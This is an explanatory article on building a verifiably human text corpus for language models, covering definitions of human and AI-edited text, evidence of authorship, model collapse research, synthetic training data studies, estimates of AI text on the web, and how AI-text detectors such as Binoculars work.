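# Keeping a Verifiably Human Text Corpus for Training and Testing AI

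## What a verifiably human corpus is and why anyone wants one

A verifiably human corpus is a collection of texts, kept for training or testing language models, with evidence that people composed the wording. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous amounts of existing text. Developers could assume that people had written nearly all of that text until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that by August 2026 about 24 percent of the web pages that crawlers can reach contained text that a model had generated or revised.

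The public web is the largest source of training text. Programs called crawlers copy it by following links from page to page and saving what they find. Deleting a page does not delete the copies already saved. Some crawlers get past paywalls by using paid accounts, as the computer scientist Ben Zhao told Scientific American. Developers split the saved text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and begin pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns the vocabulary, facts and writing patterns in its corpus. If the corpus includes the output of older models,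 the new model learns the patterns in that output too.

Testing needs far less text than training, but the text must be new to the model. A tester gives the model questions or passages and scores its answers, and the score means little if the model trained on the same items. Developers call this leak "contamination", but others use the word for synthetic text in a training corpus. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues point out in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that the two problems are unrelated. An exam paper from 2015 may be entirely human-written and still be worthless as a test because large models have already trained on it.

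Burden and colleagues, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, expect developers to want text from before 2022 mainly because of model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models that train on the output of earlier models. Others need human text too. Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a software library that records how often people use each word in many languages, but stopped in September 2024 because generated text had made the web an unreliable sample of human usage. People who measure the spread of AI text also need human text for comparison. Visokay and colleagues treated web crawls from before 2022 as almost free of AI text and used them to estimate how often their detectors wrongly flag human-written pages.

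### Where human-written text ends

Human-written text is text whose wording a person composed. AI-edited text is text that a person drafted and a language model then reworded. Synthetic text is text that a language model generated, whether someone published it on the web or made it for training. These definitions depend only on the wording, not on where the ideas or facts came from.

Researchers draw these lines in different places, which makes their figures hard to compare. Visokay and colleagues count AI-edited pages together with synthetic ones. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, keep three classes and also try to measure how much editing a text has had. Their detector estimates, for each word, whether a model changed it and how large the change was. The overall score S is then

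S = Q × M,

where Q is the share of words that the model edited and M is the average size of those edits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Light changes to 60 percent of the words (M = 0.2) give S = 0.12, and so does heavy rewriting (M = 0.8) of 15 percent of them. A simpler measure works when both versions survive. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, count the words that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited version, and divide by the length of the longer text. Ten corrected words in an essay of 500 give a ratio of 0.02.

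Four ordinary cases show how well the definitions hold up.

A spell-checked essay is still human-written, because a checker that turns "recieve" into "receive" restores the word the writer chose. When Bao and colleagues compared nine editing functions of the writing assistant Grammarly, the one that only fixes mistakes barely changed their score. But Grammarly can also paraphrase, expand and rewrite, and a student who uses those functions hands in an AI-edited essay. People disagree about even light correction. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, allows spelling and grammar help under its "Human Authored" certificate, as Pant notes in *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025). In The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025), the blogger refuses AI help even with proofreading. Either rule can work for a corpus if its keepers state which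 one they apply.

A machine translation that a person has checked is harder to classify. A person wrote the original, but the machine composed most of the sentences in the translation, and the checker mostly just approved them. For most purposes it is safer to class the translation as synthetic and the original as human-written, although one could call the translation AI-edited because a person wrote the first version. A linguist who counts Finnish words, for example, wants to know what Finns write, and a machine's Finnish doesn't show that even after a careful check for errors. If the translator discards the machine's sentences and writes new ones, the translation can be classed as human-written.

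How to classify dictated text depends on how much a model has tidied it. Speech recognition only writes down wording that a person has composed. If a model then adds punctuation and removes the "ums", that is light copyediting, which is acceptable in a lenient corpus but not in a strict one. If the model turns ten rambling minutes into four neat paragraphs, the result is AI-edited text. The finished text looks much alike in both cases, so a curator needs the recording or the raw transcript to tell them apart.

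In the last case, a person rewrites a model's draft by hand. If the person writes every sentence anew, the result is human-written under the definition, even though the model chose the points and their order. If half the model's sentences remain, the result is a mixture. Bao and colleagues found that their score falls when people edit generated text, but this does not establish the point at which the text becomes human. They mention another detector, RACE, which sorts texts into four classes according to who created them and who edited them, and that is probably a more accurate description. A curator with plenty of other material would do better to leave such texts out.

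### Accuracy and rights are separate matters

People who ask for "clean" data often want text that a person wrote, that is true, and that they may legally use. None of these properties implies another. Pant, a former technology chief of The New York Times, gives an invented example from a local newspaper's archive. An April 2019 report gives the attendance at a council hearing as 300, and an editor corrects the figure to 30 the next day. A rights record from 2020 permits the newspaper to preserve both items internally, but does not permit redistribution or model training.

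If a reporter did write the first item, it is human-written but wrong, and closed to developers. A chatbot's summary of the correction, sold inside a subscription service, could be accurate without being human-written or free to use. If a publisher lets anyone copy a synthetic page full of mistakes, that page is free to use but neither human-written nor accurate. The blogger at The Eclectic Light Company distinguishes human authorship from accuracy, claiming every mistake on the site as a human one.

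For training, the difference affects what a curator should throw away. A curator who wants a reliable encyclopedia would drop the figure of 300, while one who wants a record of how people write, and of how newspapers make and correct errors, would keep both items and the link between them.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence that a person wrote a text comes in five kinds, and each leaves a gap.

- A date can show that a text existed before good text generators were widely available. It cannot show who or what wrote the text: the Associated Press was already describing its automated reports on company earnings in 2015, as Pant points out.
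- The text itself can show that a model probably did or did not generate it. It cannot show how that particular text came about.
- An institution that screened the text, such as a publisher or an encyclopedia, can show that somebody applied a stated rule. It cannot show that every contributor obeyed.
- A digital signature, a code made with a secret key, can show which key signed a file and that nobody has altered the file since. It cannot show that the signer wrote the words, or that anything in the file is true.
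- A record of the writing, such as drafts or keystroke logs, can show a text growing over hours or days. It cannot rule out that the typist was copying from a chatbot in another window.

Of these, the date takes the least effort to use and is the strongest evidence for old material. But Burden and colleagues warn that anyone can change the date stamp on a file, so a date is useful only when it comes from a party that copied the text at the time and has kept that copy unaltered. A date also can't show that text written today is human.

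Evidence from the text itself works for any period. Shan and colleagues reduced each text to 14 simple statistics, such as sentence length and vocabulary variety, and trained a basic classifier to separate human-written from synthetic text in five genres. It was right more than 90 percent of the time with seven of the eight models they tried, and about 79 percent of the time with the eighth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The tests used equal numbers of human-written and synthetic texts, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

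The 14 statistics separated AI-edited text from generated text well, but from human text much less well. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that its word use was spread more evenly. Editing raised the variety only a little, and it lowered the entropy where generation had raised it. Neural detectors, which learn their own cues from examples, were better at detecting that text had been edited at all. The difficulty of telling edited text from human text is a problem for a corpus because contributors acting in good faith may submit AI-edited text as human.

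Institutional screening often relies on the author's word. When the Authors Guild's scheme launched in January 2025, it asked authors to register a book and sign an agreement, and did not try to infer the book's origin from its prose. This is useful because a named author with a reputation has something to lose by lying. It would be much less useful for anonymous contributors paid by the page. Rickard (2023), in *The Low-Background Steel of AI*, noted that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were using language models to do work that customers had bought as human.

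### The comparison with low-background steel

The title of Rickard's essay refers to a real material, steel made before the first nuclear tests in 1945. Steelmaking draws in air or oxygen, and after the tests the air carried traces of radioactive fallout, some of which ended up in the metal. The traces are harmless to most users, but they disturb instruments that measure very faint radiation, so builders of these instruments looked for steel from before the tests, often in old ships. Pant cites a shielded room in Richland, Washington, where scientists measure radioactivity inside the human body. Its builders used steel from the hull of the battleship USS Indiana.

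The programmer and artist Kyle McDonald drew the parallel with training data on December 5, 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. It is now most associated with the programmer John Graham-Cumming, who set up a website called Low-background Steel in March 2023 and described it in a blog post of June 10, 2025, "Low-background Steel: content without AI contamination". The site catalogues collections held elsewhere. Palmer's *We used to hoard pre-nuclear steel* lists among its entries the full Wikipedia dump of August 2022, the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg, the photo archives of the Library of Congress, wordfreq, and the Arctic Code Vault. The Arctic Code Vault holds a snapshot of every active public code repository on GitHub as of February 2, 2020, on 188 reels of film inside a mountain. Evans writes on GitHub's blog that it also holds copies of Wikipedia, and that the steel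 vault around the reels is etched with AI-generated art.

Graham-Cumming described a modest aim in a Hacker News discussion of the post, which the site frontpage reproduces: "The idea was to keep track of stuff that we know humans made." He added that he was not "allergic" to AI content, and recalled that an email filter he built in the early 2000s had worked well when it retrained on its own classifications. His evidence that humans made the material is almost entirely its date. Dates are good evidence for a novel on Project Gutenberg but somewhat weaker for the web at large, where automated publishing is older than ChatGPT.

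The steel comparison explains why anyone would stockpile old text, but it misleads about what happens next, because the shortage of clean steel largely ended. At their peak, nuclear tests added about 0.11 millisieverts a year to a natural background dose of 2.4. The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved most testing underground, and by 2008 the addition had fallen to 0.005. Ordinary new steel is now clean enough for most sensitive work. For the most demanding detectors, Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* describes custom-made stainless steel and titanium as practical replacements for salvaged steel. By contrast, synthetic text does not decay, and no treaty restricts its publication. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share of web pages has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two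 years before.

Text also has both disadvantages and advantages compared with steel. A physicist can measure a steel plate's radioactivity with an instrument, but no instrument can determine a text's authorship in the same way. A plate from 1940 still shields as well as it ever did, while a Wikipedia dump from August 2022 contains nothing about the years since. But text can be copied without being used up, and people still write new texts every day without any help from a model, though they mostly have no way to prove it.

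Whether anyone can maintain a corpus with that proof attached depends on how much human-written text new models and their tests need, how free of generated text a collection can stay as such text spreads, and who will maintain it year after year and who will pay.

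## How much human text new models need

Meta trained its first Llama language model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, list these counts beside a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that about one quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) are available for pretraining. Llama 3's count is 1.5 percent of that estimate, but the count grew more than tenfold between Llama 1 and Llama 3, and two more such increases would take it past the estimate. Developers would probably also filter out much of the available text. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, write that ever larger models have already exhausted high-quality human text, although the projections they cite only put this in the near future.

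Developers can make up for a shortage of human text with synthetic text, which they can produce in any quantity. The main argument against this is model collapse, so the amount of human text new models need depends largely on how serious that problem is.

### How a model loses rare text

The loss starts with sampling. Suppose that one sentence in a million in a human corpus contains a particular proverb, and that a model has learned this frequency exactly. A developer has the model write a million sentences and trains the next model on them alone. On average one sentence will contain the proverb, but the chance that none does is about 37 percent. If none does, the next model has no example to learn from, so the proverb will be missing from its output and from every later training set. A common word that becomes a little rarer in one generation can recover in the next, but a lost proverb does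 not return, so the losses accumulate.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The paper also describes two kinds of error that would remain even with an infinite sample. The model may be too simple for the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit.

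A normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve, shows the compounding in its simplest form. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Calculate their mean, and then their variance as the average squared distance from that mean. Draw 100 new numbers from the curve with those two values, throw the old numbers away, and repeat. The mean of a sample always lies a little closer to the sample's own points than the true mean does, so the calculated variance is on average too small, by a factor of 99/100. After k generations,

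expected variance = (1 − 1/100)^k.

The expected variance shrinks by 1 percent a generation, so after 100 generations it is about 37 percent of its original value (0.99^100). Extreme values disappear much faster. At the start, about one number in 370 lies more than three units from the centre, but with a variance of 0.37 and the same centre, only about one in 1.4 million lies that far out.

Statisticians usually divide by 99 instead of 100 to remove this bias, which keeps the expected variance at 1, but the collapse still happens. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, plotted 25 such chains with 100 samples per generation. The spread shrank towards zero in every chain, while the centres settled in different places. The average over all chains stays at 1 only because a few rare ones become enormously wide. In a typical chain, the variance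 rises or falls by around 14 percent at each step. A 14 percent fall followed by a 14 percent rise leaves 98 percent of the original variance, so the typical chain loses about 1 percent a generation.

Suresh and colleagues showed that the number of generations before the spread vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so the process is slow when samples are large. They also proved that a word occurring λ times in the original corpus has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations. A word with 1,000 occurrences has a better than 99.99 percent chance of surviving 100 generations, far more than any line of language models has had. For a word with ten occurrences, the guaranteed chance is only about 10 percent. These results assume a model that reproduces word frequencies as accurately as its sample allows, and real models may do worse.

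### The experiment behind the alarm

Most of the public concern about model collapse goes back to a paper that Shumailov and colleagues released in 2023 and published in *Nature* in July 2024. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and fine-tuned it (trained the finished model a little further) on a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. The fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

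They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, used it to write another, and kept repeating the process. They ran the whole experiment five times. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

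The measured damage was smaller than that example suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in the 2023 version of the results, perplexity rose at first and then levelled off 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept a random 10 percent of the original articles in every generation.

The design also made collapse more likely than it would be in ordinary use. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so unusual wording dropped out before sampling error had any effect. Each new dataset replaced the old one, apart from that 10 percent in one version.

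### Replacing old text or adding to it

On the web, new pages mostly join the old ones, and developers keep their earlier crawls. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how keeping the old text affects later models. They pretrained small language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The error on the original stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old.

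They explained the result with linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each generation has T data points with random noise of variance σ², and each fitted model supplies the answers for the next generation. If new data replace the old, the error of the n-th model is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

If new data join the old, it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

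The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the i-th batch is only 1/i of the pool when it arrives. The noise in that batch moves the fitted weights only 1/i as far, and the error depends on the square of that movement. When each batch replaces the earlier data instead, every generation adds its noise at full strength.

Adding data also gives later models more to train on, which might explain the benefit by itself. So Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried an intermediate case, in which each generation throws away the old data but makes a larger synthetic set, as large as the accumulated pool would have been. The error then grows roughly with the logarithm of n. The formulas give these errors, as multiples of the first model's:

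| Models in the chain | Old data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Larger synthetic sets help, but keeping the original data helps more. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proved that, in the same simplified settings, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or remain in use. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which every fitted model has a small bias and the synthetic sample must grow faster than the square of the number of rounds to avoid collapse.

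Two features of these experiments limit what they show about human text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in the language experiment were synthetic. It was enough to keep the original data in the pool, regardless of who or what wrote them. The formulas also measure error against a fixed target. A developer who adds synthetic text every year to a corpus from 2022 may keep producing models that are good only at the language of 2022.

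A model can also lose rare cases while its average error stays stable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces. The error still rose slowly when they kept all the old pictures. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

### Why researchers disagree about small shares

The most pessimistic result is by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also studied linear regression, but with a fixed share of synthetic data in a training set that keeps growing. In the simplest case,

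error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²,

where n is now the total number of data points, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. More data shrink σ²d/n towards zero but leave p²c² unchanged. So any fixed share of flawed synthetic data, even 1 percent, eventually stops further data from helping.

When the synthetic share is small, it can take a lot of data before the floor limits further gains. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1 percent gives a floor of 0.0001, and the other term falls to that level only at 10,000 data points per input. With a share of 30 percent, the floor is 0.09, which the other term reaches at about 11 points per input. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a small older language model, on children's stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the gains from more data. They expected a plateau to follow but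 did not report one for the mixtures.

Their definition of synthetic data covers any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, including human text from another period or genre. For a model that people will use in 2026, human news reports from 2015 would count as synthetic. The theorem is therefore about any such mismatch, and machine authorship is only one cause of it.

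Schaeffer and colleagues think most of the alarm comes from unrealistic set-ups. They read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight different definitions, some of which conflict. Two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other denied it because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the worst results assume developers delete all their data after training each model. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically, but they do expect models to lose some rare kinds of real data, and say nobody knows how much or how quickly.

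Schaeffer is also the second author of the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent. The case against total collapse is still strong, because developers can easily keep their old data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, repeat the common claim that collapse is irreversible and that recovery is nearly impossible. That is true of a chain of models whose original data are gone, but a developer who still has the original corpus can train a new model on it.

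The two sides partly answer different questions. In the regression by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a pool with one batch of real data and 99 synthetic batches gives an error 1.63 times that of the first model. They call this avoiding collapse because the error stays bounded. But 100 batches of real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of the first model's. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data still help, and by that standard the 99 synthetic batches did harm. Both results are correct. Together they suggest that a model can stay about as good as it was without new human text, but that unfiltered output from earlier models is no substitute for it.

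### Mixtures, verifiers and the minimum human share

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how much synthetic training data is safe. They fine-tuned the public Pythia models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on mixtures with 0 to 50 percent synthetic examples, which were the models' own unfiltered output. At 6.9 billion parameters, the score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.1 percent with no synthetic data to 22.8 with a synthetic share of 20 percent, 19.3 with 30 percent and 14.2 with half. Reading comprehension suffered less, falling from 68.2 to 60.3. They conclude that a synthetic share of up to 20 percent is safe.

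There are good reasons not to rely on that threshold. For the same model, task and 30 percent mixture, the paper gives a mathematics score of 19.3 in one place and 23.8 in another, the difference between a serious loss and almost none. It also describes performance at 20 percent as within 3 percent of the baseline, but the mathematics score fell by 5 percent of its value and the programming score by 7 percent. The experiments tested fine-tuning for particular tasks, so they provide little evidence about pretraining.

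Developers rarely train models on raw model output, and commonly pass it first through a verifier, a person or program that accepts or rejects each item. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated without a verifier, but with one they became sharp and looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

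Filtering improves the model by adding information that the verifier has and the generator lacks. Yi and colleagues proved for linear regression that repeated filtering reduces random error at first, but in the long run pulls the model towards whatever the verifier accepts as correct. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A verifier can therefore replace human text only where its judgements are reliable. A test suite can check whether a program works and an answer key can check a sum, but the verifier for an essay or a joke is another model or a person with particular tastes. Yi and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which synthetic items were selected by human preference, and the output became steadily more popular and less diverse.

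Marchi and colleagues tried to calculate the minimum ratio of new human data to new synthetic data needed to prevent collapse. Earlier work had measured the gap between the model's distribution and the human one by straight-line distance. When there are many possible outcomes, that distance can be close to zero even for two distributions with no outcome in common. Marchi and colleagues used a distance that does not have this problem and found that more human data is needed than the earlier work had implied.

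Their bound, however, is too high to use as a quota. With perfect training and ordinary sampling, it is roughly 2/δ² human samples per synthetic sample, where δ is the probability of the rarest outcome. That is eight for a fair coin, and two million if the rarest outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance. These amounts are sufficient but far from necessary, because in the same idealised case their equation returns to the human distribution with any positive ratio of human to synthetic data, however small.

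An intermediate step in the proof is more useful for planning a corpus. It shows that, if training is perfect, the long-run frequency of any outcome is at least its frequency in human text multiplied by the human share of new data. Even if the models never produce a rare idiom, it keeps at least two-thirds of its natural frequency when two-thirds of new data is human text, and at least a tenth when 10 percent is. Errors in training lower this minimum by a fixed amount, which hardly matters for common words but can remove the guarantee altogether for very rare ones.

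### Synthetic text that developers make on purpose

Developers add much of the synthetic text in training corpora on purpose. They can have a model rewrite a messy web page in clear prose, or turn it into questions and answers, and then train on the result. The new text keeps the facts of the human-written page but not its wording.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the best controlled study of this practice. The researchers, mostly at Meta, pretrained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without quality filtering. They used a model with 7 billion parameters to rephrase some of those pages and to write textbook chapters from scratch. For every mixture of these texts, they measured the loss (the average error in predicting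 the next token) on human text from other collections.

Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. But models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone at the larger data budgets. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 percent. Mixtures with one-third textbooks overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, while mixtures with two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text alone. Generators much larger than 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text.

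To estimate results for larger corpora, Kang and colleagues fitted the curve

loss = B/D^β + E,

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β describe how quickly more data help. They fitted it to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and it predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41 percent. They then extended it to 8 trillion. If the speed-up holds there, a loss that takes 1 trillion tokens of web text would take 100 to 200 billion tokens of the mixture. Only 67 to 133 billion of those would be untouched web pages, plus whatever pages went into the rephrasing.

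That would greatly reduce the amount of human text needed, but the reduction may be smaller in practice. Kang and colleagues compared the mixture with unfiltered web text, and describe rephrasing in the style of Wikipedia as similar to aggressive filtering. Developers who already filter their text carefully probably have some of the benefit already. The advantage also looked less favourable for larger models than for larger amounts of data. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models tolerate synthetic data better. Neither group tested models as large as those leading developers now train.

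The study by Kang and colleagues covers a single round of synthetic training, so it cannot show what happens when the next generator has learned from rephrased text. It also does not suggest that the synthetic text already on the web is harmless, although Visokay and colleagues estimated a share not far below 30 percent. Kang and colleagues knew which pages were synthetic and chose their source, style and share, while a developer who crawls the web controls none of these.

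### What still has to come from people

None of these experiments directly tested recent events, rare languages, or unusual styles and opinions, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

Most general training probably does not need new human text. Grammar, common vocabulary and well-documented facts appear so often in existing corpora that sampling error will hardly affect them, and developers can rephrase existing pages to get more training data from them. Programming and mathematics need even less new human text where a program can check the answer. A developer with a good archive has little reason to pay for more human text for these uses.

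To cover recent events, a developer mainly needs new records of what happened, because no model can derive last week's election result from older text. A person does not always have to write these records. An automated earnings report, for example, contains new facts even though its wording is synthetic. Interviews, eyewitness accounts and investigations do need people, so developers will always need some new human text. The amount is small compared with pretraining as a whole because a model can rephrase one reporter's account many times.

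The case for human text is stronger for rare languages, because a word that occurs only ten times in the whole corpus tends to disappear under repeated sampling. Machine translation can supply more sentences, but only with words and constructions that the translating model already knows. Verifiers are also of limited use, since a model that has seen little of a language judges it poorly, and fluent human judges may be hard to find. Those judges might be more useful writing new text than checking a machine's.

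Unusual styles and minority opinions can be rare even in a corpus written in a major language. Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events often matter to marginalised groups, and a model could become worse at representing these groups while its average score improves. Rephrasing human text removes its style by design. A model can imitate opinions people have already published, but it cannot show what they will think next year about a new law or drug. To capture those opinions, a corpus needs recent text from many different people more than it needs a large total size.

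Many developers could share one human corpus instead of each collecting their own. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) proved that when models train on each other's output, errors stay under control if every model has a path, direct or through other models, to a reliable source of data. But access to a shared corpus does not protect a developer who also trains on the output of a model that has no such path. In one of the paper's examples, a model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does a second model that learns from both the first model and a stable source. So even a developer with a good human corpus has to know where the rest of its training text came from.

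## Finding and removing machine-written text

A developer who crawls the web can run every page through a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote the text, and throw away the pages it flags. The amount of synthetic text that remains depends on the detector's errors and on how much the original crawl contained.

### How much of the web is synthetic

Visokay and colleagues have made the most careful estimate so far. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), because detectors are unreliable on shorter passages. They ran an open version of the commercial detector Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on every page with English text.

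The share of pages that a detector flags includes false alarms and leaves out misses, so it can't serve as an estimate of prevalence by itself. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and prevalence p,

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f,

which gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

Open Pangram catches about 72 percent of AI-generated English text and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human-written, English-only web pages. If it flags 26.6 percent of a set of English-only pages, the share that is AI-generated is (0.266 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 33 percent. Visokay and colleagues extended this correction by using separate false-positive rates for pages that differ in language, length, domain type and position in the web's link network. They measured false positives on 30 crawls from before 2022, and sensitivity on existing collections of labelled AI text.

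The estimate of 24 percent for August 2026 has a statistical range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent. Prevalence rose by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023 and has risen far faster since.

The share of pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text varies widely by language and domain. In August 2026, it was about 33 percent for English-only pages, 20 percent for pages that mix English with another language, and 17 percent for pages with no English. It was 29.5 percent on .com domains, 14.6 percent on .org, and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov. Most of these gaps remained when Visokay and colleagues compared otherwise similar pages.

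They also sorted domains by PageRank, a score that is higher when many high-scoring domains link to the domain. The top group has about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, Harvard and the Internet Archive, and 11.6 percent of its pages contained AI text. The bottom group has 90 percent of all domains, largely small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and 27.5 percent of its pages contained AI text. The two lowest-ranked groups accounted for 79 percent of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

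All of these figures rely heavily on open Pangram. On real web pages, Binoculars' flags were barely better than chance. Much of the labelled AI text came from models of around 2023, so open Pangram's sensitivity to the AI text of 2026 is uncertain. In the worked example above, a true sensitivity of 90 percent instead of 72 would lower the estimate from 33 to 26 percent. The published range of 1.5 points is therefore probably too narrow, although the upward trend and the gaps between groups are too large for this uncertainty alone to explain.

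### Why other studies report 10 or 50 percent

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study. They took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, and open Pangram flagged 10 percent of the pages from July 2026. They did not correct this share for the detector's errors.

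The missing correction explains only part of the gap. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72 percent, if the detector flagged 10 percent of pages, about 13 percent would contain AI text, still far below 33 percent. Pew's cut-off was probably stricter, since it produced fewer false alarms on old pages, and a stricter cut-off misses more AI text. Pew's methodology also doesn't mention a minimum page length, and very short pages are hard to classify.

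*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, gives a much higher figure because it counts only new articles. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on each of 55,400 English articles dated between January 2020 and March 2026, then averaged the results. The share of mainly AI-generated articles reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two, and has stayed close to 50 percent since early 2025. Bestvater and colleagues also found a higher share, 35 percent, among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in their samples had a date.

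The synthetic share of the whole web can rise while the share among new articles stays constant. Suppose a crawl has 100 pages, 10 of them synthetic, and 20 new pages are added, half of them synthetic. The synthetic share of the crawl rises from 10 to 17 percent, even if the share among new pages stays at half. For a developer who wants to add a year of new text to an older corpus, the share among new pages is more relevant, and it is much higher than 24 percent.

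AI text has also reached collections with editors or active communities, though apparently in smaller amounts. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* that the share of articles a commercial detector flagged in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3 percent in March 2025. Only six of the 195 flagged articles disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined long comments in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They flagged only the clearest cases and found little machine-written text overall, but the monthly share reached 8.5 percent in a forum for teenagers.

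### How detectors work

Binoculars, the detector that failed on web pages, uses statistics and needs no training on labelled examples. Language models tend to choose words to which other language models also assign high probability, so low perplexity is a sign of machine authorship. But perplexity also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked to write about a capybara working as an astrophysicist. The combination is so odd that the text has high perplexity, and a simple detector would classify it as human.

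Binoculars corrects for this with two closely related language models. One model reads the text and measures how surprising the actual words are. The detector then calculates how surprising the other model's predictions would be, on average, to the first model at the same points in the text. The score is

B = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity between the two models.

An odd subject raises both the numerator and the denominator of the Binoculars score, so much of its effect cancels out. The capybara passage has a log-perplexity of 2.20, which is high even for human text, but its score is 0.73. That implies a denominator of about 3.0. Binoculars correctly labels the passage machine-written because its score is below the 0.901 threshold.

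Hans and colleagues reported that the Binoculars detector identified more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. They tested it on news, stories, student essays and other fairly clean prose. Web pages also contain menus, product lists and repeated templates, which may be why Binoculars failed in the study by Visokay and colleagues. Binoculars also detected only 15 percent of AI text in languages other than English.

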